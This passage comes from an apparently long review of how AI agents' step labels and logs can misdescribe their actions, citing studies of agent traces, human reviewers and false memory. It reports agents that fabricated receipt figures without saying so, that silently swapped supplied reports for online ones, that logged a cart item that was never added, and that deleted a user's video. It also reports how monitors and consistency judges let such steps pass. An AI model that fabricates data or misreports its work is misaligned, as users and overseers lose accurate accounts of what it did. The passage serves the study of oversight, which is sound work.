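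Some of the steps the detectors flagged were useful. In one run, an agent tried to edit a function with a command that failed without a message. It read the function again, saw that nothing had changed, and made the edit another way. The detector flagged the second read because the agent had read the same lines 12 steps earlier. By Ding and colleagues' definition, this read wasn't redundant, because it showed the agent that its edit had failed. "Check whether the edit worked" would have been a more informative label than "read code".

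About half of the repeated reads by Claude Code resemble the duplicate backup. In these cases, a helper agent had already read the code but returned only a summary, so the main agent had to read the lines itself. The second read was redundant for the run as a whole but not for the main agent.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) also looks for waste in the structure of whole runs. One agent in the study viewed lines 2820 to 2850 of a file, then lines 2827 to 2850, then lines 2827 to 2900, because it hadn't found the end of a function. But a manual review found that none of the patterns a program had detected in the validation phase were inefficiencies. Repetition seems to be weaker evidence of waste when an agent is checking its work.

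Two steps can also duplicate each other under different labels. *TraceLite* (2026) reports that 41.75% of the results that GPT-5.6 Luna received while fixing code overlapped with another result in the same run. In one example, two different operations returned the same list of code changes. The 41.75% includes partial overlaps, so it isn't comparable with the figures for re-reading.

One of Hu and colleagues' rules does produce something close to a typical-purpose label. When an agent runs a short script directly from the command line, the program usually labels it as writing and running a test. Among such scripts that were near-copies of earlier ones, the researchers found that 81% to 93% only printed information, such as the value of a variable, with no pass or fail result. Some probably reproduced the reported bug, which the label's definition allows. But the labels for writing tests and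 running generated code made up 24% to 34% of all labels, so using them to measure how much agents test would probably give too high a figure.

### Invented data under an ordinary label

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* provides evidence about the other case, in which an action serves a different end. Wang and colleagues compared people and agents on 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data, writing a quarterly report and designing a logo. Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task, giving 48 recordings. Four agents (ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands with two different models) did the same tasks, giving another 64.

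The researchers' software split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then merged the pieces that belonged together and named the goal of each step, working up from small steps to larger ones.

The agents took 88.6% less time than the people, but their average success rate was 47.3%, compared with 84.6% for people. Some of them also hid their failures. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it entered plausible figures it had made up, and it didn't mention this in its written thoughts.

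A step's label can look ordinary even when the agent did something else. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a step was labeled "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", but the agent made up five entries and exported them to Excel. They explain that agents rarely mention their errors or deviations, so the labels often just restate the user's instruction.

This is direct evidence of a typical-purpose label in a real system. People who write a script after looking at five receipts usually want to extract the data, and the label names that purpose even though the agent did something else. The researchers don't count how often this happened. The script presumably contained the invented figures, so a labeller that read it closely might have noticed them.

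The agent's actual purpose is harder to establish. The researchers suggest that training may reward an agent for producing an output, whether or not the content is right. That might explain the behaviour, but it doesn't show what this agent was trying to do. A label could avoid the question by describing the action, as in "Write made-up figures for five receipts to a spreadsheet".

In another task, the user supplied 10-K reports, the annual reports that US companies file with regulators. An agent had trouble extracting numbers from the PDFs and suddenly began searching for 10-K reports online. Wang and colleagues don't give the label for this step, but "Search for the companies' 10-K reports" would be true but misleading. People usually search for a document because they don't have it, whereas this agent was replacing documents it couldn't read. They point out that the switch may only have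 wasted time here, because 10-K reports are public. With a company's private files, the search could have returned the wrong data.

These labels also affect comparisons between people and agents. Wang and colleagues report that human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps. A model matched the steps, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand. If the step with invented figures is labeled "extract data from receipts", it will probably match one in which a person actually read the receipts. So some of the reported similarity could come from steps with the same label but different work.

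*Offloading Score* (2026) reuses the labelling software, with the same prompts but with GPT-5.1, to compare workflows and measure how much people rely on AI. The newer model may write better labels, but no one has tested whether it still restates the instruction when the actual work was different.

### What a consistency check leaves out

In Wang and colleagues' consistency check, 92.8% of human steps and 95.6% of agent steps passed. The judge was Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same model that had named the steps. It was instructed to answer yes if the actions were an attempt to make progress towards the goal, even if they hadn't achieved it, and also if it received no actions.

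The evidence the judge saw also depended partly on the agents' own accounts. The researchers had no access to the commands that ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran, so they inferred the actions in half of the agent recordings from the agents' written thoughts. If an agent's thoughts leave out a deviation, the inferred actions may leave it out too.

The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human ones and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.637, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly every step passed, so most of the agreement concerns easy cases. If people also rejected about 6% of steps, as the judge did, this kappa means they confirmed roughly two-thirds of its rejections. That is reasonable agreement about consistency, but it doesn't show that either the people or the judge could recognise a wrong purpose.

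Agents scored higher than people on consistency even though their work succeeded much less often. This was possible because the check didn't require success. A fabricated spreadsheet could pass as an attempt to make progress, especially if the judge had only the agent's description of what it did.

Even a better judge would miss some typical-purpose labels, because a consistency check covers only one purpose at a time. In terms of Bayes' rule, the judge assesses whether the actions are reasonably likely given the purpose in the label, but not whether they are as likely or more likely given another purpose. Even after someone edits the copied spreadsheet, a judge who sees only the label "Back up the customer file" may pass it, since people occasionally edit backups. The earlier calculation favoured a draft over a backup after the edit only because it compared the two purposes.

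Wang and colleagues' second check doesn't test for redundancy, although they describe it as testing whether each step is distinguishable from its neighbours and not repetitive. The prompt in their appendix asks whether a step keeps to one goal or mixes several topics. A step that runs a test for the twenty-second time keeps to one goal, so it could be among the 98.1% of agent steps that passed.

*CUA-Master* (2026) uses a stricter check to select training examples from tutorial videos. It prompts a model to reject an example if the title names a goal that the steps don't perform or visibly complete, "even if the individual actions are locally plausible". This should exclude a refused paste if the refusal is visible. The draft would still pass under the title "Back up the customer file", because the steps visibly make a copy.

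Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues make the related criticism that labels like Wang and colleagues' don't separate what an action does from what it acts on and what changes as a result. A reader who doubts the stated goal therefore has only the log to compare it with.

### The benefit of the doubt

People who judge agents' actions sometimes work under a rule that favours the usual explanation. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) collected 2,264 actions by computer-use agents to test software that stops an agent before it does something the user didn't want. Three annotators judged each action, marking it as misaligned if it followed malicious instructions on the screen, caused harm the user didn't want, or had nothing to do with the task, and as aligned otherwise.

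The annotation guide instructed annotators to judge only the current action, in the context of the run, and to prefer "aligned" if the action could plausibly support the user's objective. It listed actions that should usually be labeled this way, such as exploration, attempts to recover from an error, and wrapping up at the end.

The rule makes sense because useful work often includes detours, and the guide warns against penalising normal steps. False alarms are also harmful when software acts on them. Only about half of the actions flagged by two earlier methods were misaligned. When the researchers used these methods to supervise an agent on ordinary tasks, its success rate fell from 39.0% to about 36.5%. With their own method, which raised fewer false alarms, it was 39.6%.

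*Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of how agents recover from mistakes, takes a similar approach. Its error-detection prompt tells the model to flag only clear errors, "not merely suboptimal actions", and adds that an action may look wrong in isolation but be right in context.

The rule's weakness is that it excuses any action for which someone can think of a legitimate purpose. An annotator who saw the agent copy the customer file during a task about backups would mark the action as aligned, even if the agent was making a draft nobody had asked for. The annotators agreed closely (multi-rater kappa of 0.84), but part of that agreement may come from sharing a rule for doubtful cases.

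The rule also affects what the benchmark can measure. Ning and colleagues' software caught 89.9% of the actions that followed malicious instructions, 73.8% of the harmful ones and 67.7% of those that were merely irrelevant. They reasonably argue that missing an irrelevant action usually does less damage. But if the annotators gave an irrelevant action the benefit of the doubt, the benchmark labels it as aligned, and software that lets it through is scored as correct. The software's true catch rate for irrelevant actions could therefore be lower than 67.7%.

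An action that harms the user can count as misaligned even when it has a plausible innocent purpose. In one run, a user wanted the subtitles from a video saved as a separate file, and the agent saved them and then deleted the original video. The deletion could plausibly be labeled "Clean up the workspace", and the guide excuses legitimate wrapping up, but it still counts as misaligned because the user lost a file. The researchers had staged this run by inserting a deletion that an agent had carried out under separate instructions. They imagined cleaning up as the motive, so the label would name a purpose that no agent had.

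The rule is harder to justify for step labels than for software that interrupts an agent. A mistaken interruption can stop useful work, whereas a labeller can leave out the purpose, as in "Copy the customer file to another folder", without implying that the action was wrong.

Judging actions one at a time also hides waste that builds up. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that actions that look harmless individually can be unjustified when repeated or combined. Their software keeps a written summary of the run, which may help, but they leave a fuller treatment to future work. In the coding run where the agent ran the same tests 22 times, each repetition could plausibly have supported the task, so an annotator following the guide would probably have marked all 22 as aligned.

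## What people miss when they review an agent's list of steps

Annotators must judge every action in a run, but an agent's users decide how much of the list to read. Several research teams have watched people review these lists, usually by giving them a finished run and asking whether the agent got it right. None set out to test typical-purpose labels, but their studies show how people use a list of steps and, in one case, what happened when an entry was false.

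### July 4th in the list, July 9th on the screen

For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people review five tasks each, including booking a trip, filling a shopping cart and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Three existing agents did the tasks. Manus listed its steps and linked each one to a screenshot, ChatGPT Agent showed its activity in a recording that users could slide through, and Browser Use provided only screenshots.

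The most common agent error was a mismatch between the action in the list and the one the agent carried out. In the trip task, the list said "click July 4th" for the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. As with the refused paste, the entry names the right aim but the result is different. The researchers don't report how many such mismatches they saw.

Participants usually started with the final screenshot. If it looked wrong, they skimmed the list or the recording, then went back to the beginning and compared each step's description with its screenshot. So they made the comparison that would expose a false entry only after something else had made them suspicious. The final screenshot may well show a wrong date in a booking, but it won't show that a backup is missing from a mailing task.

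In 5 of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an existing error for reasons other than false entries in the list. Two of these trials involved a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport, and it was unclear whether choosing it counted as a mistake. In the other three, which involved the cooking game Overcooked, participants saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself. Browser Use played the game in those trials, so participants had no list to review.

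The study is therefore good evidence that these agents often produced false entries, but not that people usually miss them. The participants were also probably more careful than people at work, because they were thinking aloud about whether the agent was right and had practised by checking every step of their first task.

### A cart with two items

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a reader who believed a false log entry. In the first of their three studies, twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log recorded that the agent had added three items. The participant believed this, although the cart in the browser held only two items.

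This was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the pizza task. Participants and the agent together did worse on the other tasks, failing five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium membership.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed. The researchers don't quote the trace for this step, but a label such as "Find the youth ticket price" would hide the estimate, just as "extract data" hid the invented receipts.

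People who noticed a problem didn't always check it. One participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway, much as some students trusted function names they sensed were wrong. Other participants focused on the final answer and opened the trace only if something looked unlikely.

Readers can learn little about an agent's actions from its final message alone. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only a coding agent's final message, the model could reconstruct about a fifth of the action log. They didn't test human readers.

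### A process that looks reasonable

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three shorter ways to present a trace. Twelve employees, eight of whom had been in the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They saw a handmade summary in one of the three formats and could also open the full trace.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary was a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the agent's assumptions.

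| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The difference between 39% and 65% is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages represent 9 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict for some tasks.

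Six of the twelve participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

Typical-purpose labels would make this way of judging especially unreliable, because a list of them will look reasonable even if several steps went wrong.

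Reading the agent's process sometimes exposed an error. In a task involving reviews by people with children, one participant rejected the answer because the agent had never checked whether the reviewer had a child. A missing step like this is easier to notice than a listed step that didn't do what its label implies.

### Checklists that repeat the agent's mistakes

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Users could click on a requirement to go to the text and screenshots that supported it. Twelve new participants from a large technology company judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

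The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which gives the gap between two averages in standard deviations. They treat 0.2 as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
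| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because people rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. So the new interface helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident about the ones they missed. With so few participants, these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in confidence about missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and the intervals for the other three effects include zero.

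The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the trace, so if the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist showed a tick. This was realistic, because a program that builds a checklist from a trace alone would produce the same error, but it also repeated the trace's false statement more prominently on the screen. One participant was wary of the ticks because they gave no indication of uncertainty.

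*HANSEL* reports a similar rise in confidence. Fourteen people checked eight answers from web agents, half of them wrong, and submitted a corrected answer if they found a mistake. For half the tasks, they had a list of steps and links to the websites. For the others, they also had working copies of the pages the agent had relied on, with its searches and filters still in place.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 60.7% of trials with the links and 67.9% with the working pages. Accuracy across all trials did not differ significantly, but average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

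A language model had given each working page a short title summarising what the agent did there. One participant read the titles first to decide which steps to check carefully. This saves time, but it would work badly with typical-purpose labels because the steps that most need checking would have ordinary titles.

### A step that ran but had no effect

The closest case to a typical-purpose label is in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs. In some sessions, they had a chat window with the agent's answer and a checklist of completed steps. In others, they also had a graph of the run, with lines showing which steps used the results of earlier ones.

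| What went wrong | Noticed with the chat alone | Noticed with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a European location | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt mixed up where to send relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt didn't mention a third sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the stored reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

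In the last task, the agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the reviews already in the spreadsheet, then added the whole batch, including the reviews that were already there. People normally read existing entries before adding more to avoid duplicates. A label such as "Check for existing reviews" would suggest that the agent had read them for that purpose, and the step would be in the right place in the list.

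The graph had no line from the stored reviews to the step that should have used them. This was a clue, but four of the six people who had the graph missed the error. A list of labels doesn't normally show how one step uses another's result, so its readers wouldn't have had this clue.

The missing third sheet was much easier to notice. One participant saw two branches in the graph and said there should be a third. Another reasoned that the graph logged everything the agent did and had no step for writing to that sheet. As with the reviewer who might have had a child, people were better at noticing an absent step than one that was present but ineffective.

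The final output often falsely reassured participants. One participant who missed the fictional location saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and assumed the screening had worked. They compared this to trusting the summary on a bank statement without checking each entry.

Every run in this study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The results therefore don't show whether the graph also made people suspicious of good runs. Each row of the table represents only 11 or 12 sessions.

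### Programmers who trusted a passing check

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who could program in Python. A coding agent wrote six functions for each of them. Two were correct, two had a visible failure that the supplied checks caught, and two had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

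The study tested program code, not step labels, but a passing check and a green tick beside a label can both suggest that a step achieved its purpose when it only met a narrower condition.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

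Most participants did check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage of checking | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the required checks | 65 of 71 |
| They examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| They produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| They recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| They fixed the defect | 26 |

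Participants fixed the other two defects by less targeted means. The largest drop in the table is between the first two rows, where people reran a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, a function that should have subtracted refunds from members' charges ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. For the refused paste, the equivalent test is to open the destination folder and look for the copy, which would probably be more useful than asking the agent whether it had backed up the file.

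Nine of twelve participants fixed the refund defect, but only one of twelve fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This suggests that careful checking takes time, although the longer figure presumably includes repair time.

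### When readers notice a mismatch

A recent failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants in the programming study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Just six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds for lists of steps, a few ordinary successes after an error could lead readers to relax again.

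Comparing sources of evidence seems to help more reliably. In the study with the graph, participants who looked only at the final output judged the run correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, and the two who looked only at the graph were both wrong. Participants who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the prompt or rerunning a step, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. But Wu and colleagues let participants choose how to review a run, so those who compared sources may have been more careful in other ways.

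It may also help to review a few steps at a time. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that either stopped at selected points for confirmation or ran to the end. The stops reduced the total time by 13.5% on average, and each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to review. The saving was about 29% when the error came early, but late errors took slightly longer to handle with the stops. The experiment mainly compared times, so it doesn't show whether people missed fewer errors.

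The method for choosing these stops also assumes that if the user confirms one step, all the earlier ones were correct. After a refused paste, a user who confirms a later screen that doesn't show the backup folder would also be approving the backup without having seen it.

A false label is therefore easiest to notice when a nearby screenshot contradicts it and the reader has a reason to compare the two. A nearby screenshot contradicted the label in the case of the wrong date in July, and one would also do so for a refused paste with a visible error message. No nearby screenshot would contradict the label for the draft copy, so the reader would have to connect the label with someone editing the copy later. Most people in the review study missed a connection of this kind even when they had a graph.

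None of these studies changed only the label, so they can't show how many errors people miss because of a typical-purpose label. To test this, researchers could show two groups the same run, including the later edit, but label the copying step "Back up the customer file" for one group and "Copy the customer file to another folder" for the other. They could then ask both groups whether a backup exists.

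## Why a typical description seems right to its reader

Even careful readers can overlook a false entry in a list of steps. Psychologists have found similar oversights in people reading stories, watching short films or answering quiz questions. None of these experiments used step labels, so they offer possible reasons why readers miss a wrong label but don't measure how often each one applies.

### Remembering what usually happens

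Most people can describe a restaurant meal without thinking of a particular one. Psychologists call this general knowledge of a routine a script, which covers the usual people, objects, actions and result. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked students to list about 20 things that people do in a familiar routine. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal mentioned 730 actions in total, and only four of these were actions that no other student mentioned.

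The researchers then tested how scripts affect memory. Eighteen students read 18 short stories about routines such as seeing a doctor. Each story left out many of the routine's usual actions. About 20 minutes later, the students wrote down what they remembered, as accurately as they could. Between 19% and 31% of the actions they recalled were usual for the routine but had not been in the story. The share was lowest when a student had read only one story of that kind, and higher when they had also read a related one, such as a story about visiting a dentist.

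In another experiment, 45 students rated how sure they were that they had read a sentence, from 1 (sure they had not) to 7 (sure they had). Sentences from the stories averaged 5.46, usual actions that the stories had left out averaged 3.91, and other sentences the students had not read averaged 1.71. When students had read three related stories, the average for the omitted actions rose to 4.81. An analyst who reads many logs of the same office task could make a similar mistake and remember a check from one session as part of another.

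People also make these errors about events they have lived through. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* (Rosendaul, Su and Ceci, 2023) gives the example of children who say a doctor listened to their heart with a stethoscope when the doctor had not.

The experiment most similar to reading a label that states a purpose is in *The "soap opera" effect in story recall* (Owens, Bower and Black, 1979). Participants read about a character's dull activities, and some also knew what the character was worrying about, such as an unwanted pregnancy. Those who knew the motive distorted many of the dull details when recalling the story. The researchers suggest that people use a motive to decide what actions mean, which ones matter and how they connect. A wrong purpose in a label could presumably affect memory in the same way, but the experiment did not test false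 motives.

People can remember unusual events even when a story follows a familiar script. When Bower and colleagues added interruptions to their stories, students recalled 53% of the interruptions and 38% of the routine actions. They remembered obstacles best (60%), such as a menu in a language the customer can't read. They recalled 42% of simple errors, such as a waitress bringing the wrong dish, and the small difference from routine actions may be due to chance. A refused paste that stops the work is an obstacle, so readers would probably remember it if the list mentioned it, but the label "Back up the customer file" leaves it out.

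### Endings that viewers never saw

People can also remember an unfinished action as complete. Raykov, Varga and Bird (2023), in *False Memories for Ending of Events*, showed people 24 clips, each under a minute long. Half stopped just before someone completed an action, such as a baseball batter hitting the ball. Viewers later saw a short cue for each clip and described what had happened, especially at the end. The table shows how often they added events from after the clip stopped.

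| Experiment | Interrupted clips | Comparison clips |
|---|---|---|
| Recall after a week | 42.5% | 8.2% |
| The same, without asking viewers to predict what would come next | 36.4% | 7.6% |
| New clips of equal length, recall after a week | 26.1% | 7.3% |
| First set of clips, recall in the same session | 12.4% | 2.1% |
| New clips, recall in the same session | 8.4% | 0.3% |

The percentages cover only clips the viewers remembered. Viewers made fewer of these errors in the same session than after a week, but the error rates for the two kinds of clip already differed in that session.

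In a further experiment, viewers could replay a longer version of each clip and mark where the original had stopped. On average, they placed the end slightly too early for both kinds of clip, so the main analysis showed no sign of invented endings. An unplanned analysis that counted only late answers found more of them for the interrupted clips (31% compared with 22%), but the researchers consider the result hard to interpret.

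The finding may explain why someone who watched an agent start pasting a file would tell a colleague a week later that the file was backed up. It applies less to a reader who still has the log open and can check the screenshot, much as these viewers could replay the clip.

People can make a similar error within a second if what happens next fits. In *Filling the gap despite full attention*, Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019) used football clips in which a player prepared to kick or throw the ball and the video then cut to another view of the pitch. In half of the clips, they removed the last 160 milliseconds before the cut, including the moment when the player kicked or released the ball. They told viewers this and asked them to report whether they had seen that moment.

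Viewers reported seeing the missing moment of contact more often when the next shot showed the ball in flight than when it showed something unrelated, such as players getting ready for a free kick. The published test statistics imply that showing the ball in flight made viewers worse at telling clips with the contact from clips without it, by about 0.7 standard deviations when they responded during the clip and about 0.9 when they responded afterwards. In a second experiment, replacing the next shot with a white screen did not increase false reports. The researchers conclude that viewers inferred the contact from its consequence rather than simply expecting it.

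A later step in a list can supply a consequence of this kind. Suppose the paste fails and the agent goes on to edit the original file. A careful person would edit the file after making a backup, so the label "Edit the customer file" makes the previous label look true. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest hiding the consequence from people who review video evidence. Someone reviewing a log could similarly judge the paste before reading the later steps. The effect may be much weaker in a log, however, because an error message usually stays on the screen for longer than 160 milliseconds.

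A list of step labels covers a longer activity than a kick. In *How does it end?*, Şimşek, Aydın and Huff (2024) studied activities such as preparing breakfast and cleaning a room. They cut each one down to about a minute of eight-second shots, taken either from the middle of sub-activities or from the transitions between them. Some summaries also showed the end of the whole activity, such as the person carrying a tray out of the kitchen. Viewers then watched short clips and said whether each had been in the summary.

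The 137 viewers in the first experiment falsely recognised the most clips when the summary showed both the transitions and the final ending. Neither feature had a significant effect alone, although the researchers had predicted that each would. The evidence for the combined effect was modest (p = 0.038). In a second experiment with 88 viewers, summaries made from the ends of sub-activities produced more false recognition than summaries made from their beginnings.

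Şimşek and colleagues warn that video summaries may lead people to believe they have seen more than they have. A list of step labels is also a summary, and a label like "Back up the customer file" suggests how the step ended. But its readers may have seen none of the events, so they would form a belief about what happened rather than misremember what they saw.

### A wrong word that fits

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two" without noticing the wrong name, although they know the story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson reported this in 1981, and psychologists now call it the Moses illusion. The wrong word has to fit the context for people to miss it. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, explain that Moses and Noah have a lot in common, and that far fewer people are fooled if the question names Nixon.

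Beucler and colleagues gave 100 people 20 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong word. They warned people that some questions were impossible to answer, and one option was that the question couldn't be answered in that form. People first had to answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses. Then they saw the question again and could take as long as they liked. A second experiment, with another 100 people, used a four-second limit and a harder pattern.

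| Correct answers | Questions with a wrong word | Normal questions |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, quick answer | 20.4% | 89.1% |
| First experiment, final answer | 35.9% | 92.0% |
| Second experiment, quick answer | 13.3% | 85.9% |
| Second experiment, final answer | 34.4% | 90.8% |

Even with a warning and unlimited time, people missed about two-thirds of the wrong words. Ignorance explains little of this. The researchers chose well-known facts, and in an earlier study with similar questions, leaving out answers from people who didn't know the fact lowered the error rate only from 54% to 52%. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) points out that readers often accept a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean and later show that they know it is the Pacific.

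Some people seem to have sensed a problem without identifying it. In the first experiment, participants' confidence in a quick answer averaged 72.1% when they had missed a wrong word and 90.3% when they had correctly answered a normal question. But this doubt was weakest for the questions that fooled the most people. If labels work the same way, readers will feel least doubt about the wrong labels that fit best.

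Making people read more carefully can have a drawback. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* describes two experiments in which a hard-to-read font helped people notice the wrong name but reduced the share of correct answers to normal questions.

The Moses illusion can explain why a reader misses a wrong label only if the reader has the fact that contradicts it. The trip-booking agent's list gave July 4th and the screenshot showed July 9th, so a reader who looked at both had that fact. The two dates are easy to confuse, although comparing two things on a screen is probably easier than checking a question against memory. Someone who reads "Back up the customer file" and has never heard that the copy is a draft doesn't have the contradicting fact.

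### When agreement adds no evidence

In all these experiments, people made mistakes even though they had evidence of what happened or knew the relevant fact. Someone who reads only the label can reason perfectly and still be misled, because the label and the reader's expectation come from the same common knowledge.

People who write templates know the same office routines as the people who read the labels, and language models learn about those routines from human-written text. The students' restaurant lists show how similar people's knowledge of a routine can be. A labeller that relies on this knowledge will tend to choose the phrase the reader would have chosen, so the label seems right only because it matches what the reader already assumed.

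Suppose the reader knows that nine out of ten copies of the customer spreadsheet are backups, as in the office described earlier. If the labeller writes "Back up the customer file" every time someone copies the spreadsheet, the label doesn't help the reader tell a backup from a draft, so the reader's probability that the copy is a backup should stay at 0.9.

Now suppose the reader treats the label like a report from a colleague who has checked what the copy was for, and who is right 90% of the time whatever the purpose. The calculation would then be:

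(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99

This reader would expect about one wrong label in a hundred, but ten are wrong. Their only mistake is counting the label as independent evidence.

Bower and colleagues describe how easily observers can misread someone's actions. In American football, a quarterback may fake a running play before passing so that the defenders react to the wrong plan. A second defender who saw the same movement would probably make the same inference, so asking him wouldn't help much. Similarly, a labeller and a reader who both rely on the copy and paste may infer the same wrong purpose.

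Nothing in the wording of a typical label shows that it's wrong, so even a suspicious reader can't find the error by studying it. A strange label, such as "Translate the customer file", might prompt the reader to open the log.

This explanation works well for the draft and the duplicate backup, where the evidence is often somewhere the reader hasn't looked. It doesn't explain why some participants who reviewed agents' runs missed contradictions that were in front of them.

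### How an experiment could separate the explanations

Comparing two labels, as suggested earlier, could show that a label misleads people, but not why. The explanations lead to different predictions for readers who have evidence against the label, such as a refused paste or a later edit to the copy.

| Explanation | The reader sees only the label | The evidence is on the screen | The reader saw the evidence but answers later from memory |
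|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge alone | Wrong | Right | Right, apart from ordinary forgetting |
| Script memory or completed endings | Wrong | Mostly right | Often wrong, in favour of the usual purpose or result |
| Shallow checking, as in the Moses illusion | Wrong | Often wrong | Often wrong |

All three explanations predict errors when readers see only the label, so an experiment limited to that condition couldn't distinguish between them. The researchers would also need to record whether each reader opened the evidence. Otherwise, they might conclude that a reader had missed a contradiction in a screenshot when the reader had never looked at it.

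The group with the neutral label is the baseline. If its members also say that a backup exists, their own expectation is enough to cause the error, and the typical-purpose label causes only any additional mistakes. Each misleading run also needs a matching run with a real backup, so that readers gain nothing by distrusting every label.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than most studies of people reviewing agents. If each person gave one answer, it would need nearly 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 40% to 60%.

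## Writing labels that follow what was done

A labeller will write "Back up the customer file" for a refused paste, a duplicate backup and a draft alike if it lacks the evidence to tell them apart, or if it has the evidence but uses the usual phrase anyway. Developers can change what evidence the labeller receives and what it may write. Researchers designed most of the methods below for other purposes, so the results rarely measure the accuracy of step labels directly.

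### Describing the change first

*UI-Evol* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "subjective" record of an agent's run, which lists the actions the agent meant to take, from an "objective" record, which comes from the screenshots. A model receives the screenshots from before and after each action, along with the code the agent ran. It first describes the earlier screenshot without mentioning the later one, then lists the operations that led from one to the other. It must pair each operation with a visible consequence, such as the replacement of 12 occurrences of a word after a click on "Replace All".

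If only the clock has changed, the model has to write "No operations performed". If it can't compare the screenshots, it has to write "Unable to determine operations".

In one run, an agent had to capitalise every word in a document and was instructed to select the whole text by dragging. It selected only part of the text, and its next drag moved that part to the end of the document. A label based on the instructions would have been "Select all the text", but the reconstructed record named the passage the agent had actually selected. In the read-only folder example, a labeller working this way would check whether the paste had created a new file and would find an error message instead.

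"No operations performed" would be a poor label for a paste that the system drops without a message, because the operator still pressed the keys. The researchers remove such actions as noise, which makes sense when comparing a run with a plan, but removing them from a list of steps would hide a failed attempt. "Pressed paste, no visible change" would record the attempt.

The researchers used the reconstructed record to improve the instructions for the agent's next attempt. On OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks, the average success rate rose from 19.5% to 22.0% with GPT-4o and from 25.6% to 28.4% with o3. These are small gains with old models. They also depend on a second stage, in which a model criticises the instructions, so they don't show whether the descriptions of the actions were accurate.

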